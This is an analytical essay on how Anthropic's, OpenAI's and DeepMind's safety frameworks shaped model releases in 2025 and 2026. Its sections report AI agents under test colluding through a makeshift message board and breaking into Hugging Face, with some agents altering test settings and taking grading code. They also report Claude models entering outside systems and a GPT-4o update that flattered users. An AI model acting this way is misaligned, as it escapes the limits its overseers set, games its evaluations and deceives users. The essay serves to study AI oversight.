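A company writing a safety framework begins by imagining a harm, much as Herman Kahn did at RAND. One harm in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is somebody with an undergraduate science degree using AI to make a biological weapon. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it needs stronger safeguards or has to stop. In this case, the threshold is an AI that can "significantly help" such a person make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Staff test new models for this ability. If a model has it, or they can't rule it out, the company adds filters that block dangerous answers and makes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, harder to steal.

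OpenAI made forecasting an explicit part of this process. Its first framework, from 2023, assigned a Preparedness team to forecast risks, test for them, and report to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff (OpenAI). The team resembled a foresight unit, but it had a fixed place in the release process.

The weakest step is often the testing, because when tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, the result depends on the judgement of people whose employer wants to release it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic had judged in February 2026 whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could automate AI research. Models already scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer use them to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. It also surveyed its own staff about whether the model could replace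 an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but conceded that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who decides and who can object

| | Anthropic, July 2026 version | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Google DeepMind, September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a deputy, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
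| Who can object or overrule | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case; the Trust can demand an outside review | Board can reverse a decision | No separate body named |
| What the company may waive | Its recommendations for the whole industry | Some safeguards, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Some measures, if other developers do not adopt similar ones |

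At all three companies, most of the people who assess risks have no authority to decide on releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an exception, who both runs the policy and approves releases. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of its directors, normally learns of a decision after the two executives have made it. Anthropic needs approval from the Trust and the board only when it relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger rivals already create.

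An extra check makes sense there, because any company could use the argument. But the Trust's independence is limited. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a delay, but the company's leaders make the final decision, according to AI News. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold, meaning it could create entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models when the framework came out.

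Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter in its early versions, which committed the company not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

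This worry is reasonable but circular, because no company has to go first if each will wait only when the others do. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, recalled Anthropic employees telling him to hold the company to the earlier policy as an explicit commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* saw a benefit in the new risk reports, which let Anthropic state publicly that the industry's risks are unacceptable even when it decides to proceed.

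Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition will seldom hold.

### Biological weapons and the releases of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, which it had not used before. In one trial, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards, but not that it had crossed it.

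Opus 4 therefore shipped with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model. A large model's weights take up so much space that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, giving security staff a chance to notice.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a similar model, on the same day without these safeguards, apparently because it was further from a threshold. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42% in the trial. If Anthropic had added the classifiers only because it feared bad publicity, it would probably have put them on both models.

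The order of events is also evidence that the framework had influence. Anthropic published a plan for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the launch, with much the same layers of filtering and monitoring. Its engineers had to start work before anyone knew which model would need the safeguards. If they had waited for a dangerous test result, they would probably have had to choose between delaying the launch and releasing the model without protection.

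However, Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it had to meet it at launch. It changed a footnote so that the standard no longer required protecting the model from sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with legitimate access. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger was a large number of users getting round the filters. This may well be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the standard determined the company's security or the company adjusted the standard to fit the security it had.

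OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. In June 2025 it had predicted that its coming models would reach High capability in biology. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer to carry out tasks, and treated it as having reached that level, although OpenAI had no definite evidence that it had. The company used one classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a second, more capable model to judge whether the content was dangerous.

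OpenAI changed ChatGPT agent but still released it. A biology student could now be refused an answer that an earlier product might have given. OpenAI might have added such filters without its framework, since its main competitor had just done so. But the forecast, the rule and the product followed in that order within about three months, a sequence that can't be shown for most of Shell's refineries.

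### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's safety framework had no effect on a flawed release in April 2025. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI then published an unusually candid explanation. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard test results were good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Its managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease, which the company called the wrong decision. One probable cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

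Ten days before the update, OpenAI published its revised framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The revision dropped persuasion as a tracked risk and left it to other policies. Even the old category might not have caught the update's flattery, because it mainly covered political manipulation. Nobody had set a threshold for flattery, so the testers who noticed it had no rule to invoke.

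OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements looked good. This changed its release process more directly than most forecasts have, but it happened only because of a public embarrassment.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model could hack into computer systems. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

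This is the clearest case of an AI company withholding a finished product because of a harm it expected. But the decision did not follow from a capability threshold, so the executives evidently relied on their own judgement. The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage their users, and automated research. None of them covers hacking, and the policy's change log lists no removal of such a threshold.

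Anthropic may also have had commercial motives for restricting Mythos. A restricted launch attracts publicity, and it suits a company that cannot serve every customer at once. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding the flaws. The concern about hacking was therefore well founded, even if the restriction also helped Anthropic commercially.

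The restriction delayed public access to this class of model by about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A customer who asked it to break into a server might get an answer from a model less able to do so. Two months is long enough for a large company to fix the most serious flaws in its software, but a short time to repair software worldwide. Anthropic changed the product's timing and design but still sold it to the public.

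### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR published its *Brief independent investigation* of the incident in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

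OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was badly suited to preventing this, because it requires safeguards before deployment for a High-capability model, but during development only for a Critical one. Staff have to run a model to find out how capable it is, and at Hugging Face the test itself caused the harm. To follow its own framework safely, a company needs to contain a model as if it were dangerous until it knows how capable the model is.

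Anthropic had made the same mistake on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. One break-in happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

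These incidents made executives and politicians take the risks more seriously. METR's president testified about them at a Senate hearing in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate.

The effect of risk planning on releases is less clear. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests. The quick announcement suggests that the threshold mattered to OpenAI's leaders, though after the break-in they could hardly have kept such a result quiet. By December the company was selling a model called GPT-6.2 Astra, so the finding did not permanently block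 Astra's release. OpenAI's decision in October to shelve a model that had failed its safety tests is stronger evidence that tests can stop a release.

### What embedded evaluators can see, publish and block

A company that writes its own rules, runs its own tests and judges the results needs an outside check. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators can question employees and see unpublished data. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. By the end of November, it was also working on similar terms with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

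OpenAI followed a month later, in mid-November, with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed subject and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Amodei has long argued that good practice at one company puts pressure on the others. OpenAI's decision is some evidence for this, although the Hugging Face incident had also given OpenAI its own reason to let outsiders in.

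None of these evaluators can block a release. Unlike a bank examiner, METR can't call on a regulator with legal powers. It can only publish its findings, and the company can cut material before publication.

METR's first review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what outsiders can find even with little access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The review was done under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but the company made no redactions, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change after it read the draft.

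They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

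For a second review in November, METR had much more access but less freedom to share what it saw. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore know that METR disagreed with parts of Anthropic's account, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

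### A threshold met by expectation

The November review assessed whether AI had begun to speed up AI development. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this because very fast progress could bring on all the other dangers before the safeguards were ready. The threshold would be met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be met if the company were to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, with automated research as a plausible cause of much of the increase.

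In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that achieved that in one year would have doubled the pace.

Anthropic narrowed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that its August risk report covered. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools restored it to its normal speed, they would have doubled the pace. Under the narrower definition this would not count, because the overall trend would not be accelerating.

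That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. On the scale of Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times instead of 81. The difference is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

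On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the safety report was about a single model and the prospectus was about the overall trend.

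Here a large technology company formally declared that a forecast had triggered the company's own rule. There is a good reason to allow forecasts to do this, because benchmarks test finished models, and by the time an acceleration shows up in the scores, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, and METR lists the company's forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind or how much it expected progress to accelerate.

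The finding changed very little in practice, at least at first. For this threshold, the policy lists ambitious security research, detailed records of all important AI development, systematic checks on Claude's behavior, better attacks on the company's own safeguards, and published reports on all of this. Anthropic had already launched the security research by April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its goal for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, when an automated system matched or beat the outsiders it pays for finding weaknesses. These plans were already under way, so the finding may have added urgency but did not start them.

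The policy also requires an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. The finding did not clearly trigger this requirement, which would have been its most definite consequence. The policy applies the term to a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had said that the trend had crossed it, not any existing model. On a strict reading, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2 without an outside review. METR was already reviewing its reports, so the gap may not matter for now, but it would if the two organisations fell out.

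Anthropic did not revise the policy either. It told investors it was still "evaluating the implications", and on 2 December it still listed the July version as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

### The six-week delay

On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, which is true of a model that helps build its successor or can escape from a test.

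Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. News reports conflated several measures. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, by six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). CyberScoop instead described a six-week delay to a model's release. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, and limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

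Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

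These are real decisions to stop, and a six-week delay would use up almost half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. In October, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but the company then briefly slowed down on its own.

The safety framework did not require the delay. It obliges Anthropic to wait mainly when the company is clearly ahead or when its competitors have better safeguards, and Anthropic claimed neither. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models, and that no incident had caused the decision. He did not attribute the decision to the threshold announced 20 days earlier.

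The finding may still have contributed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called for slower progress because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer, the same concern that motivated the threshold. Most plausibly, similar evidence persuaded the chief executive and produced the formal finding, and he then used his own authority to order the delay. In that case, the forecast affected what Anthropic did, but mainly because the person who could make the decision believed it.

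Outside pressure is another possible cause. Anthropic's shares had begun trading that month, and on the first day more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. If Anthropic decided to cancel training in early November, the Axios article appeared too late to explain the decision, but Amodei did not give the exact date. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

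In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause neither possible nor desirable. Neither author can yet cite a model that the six weeks made safer, because the new training run will not begin until January at the earliest.
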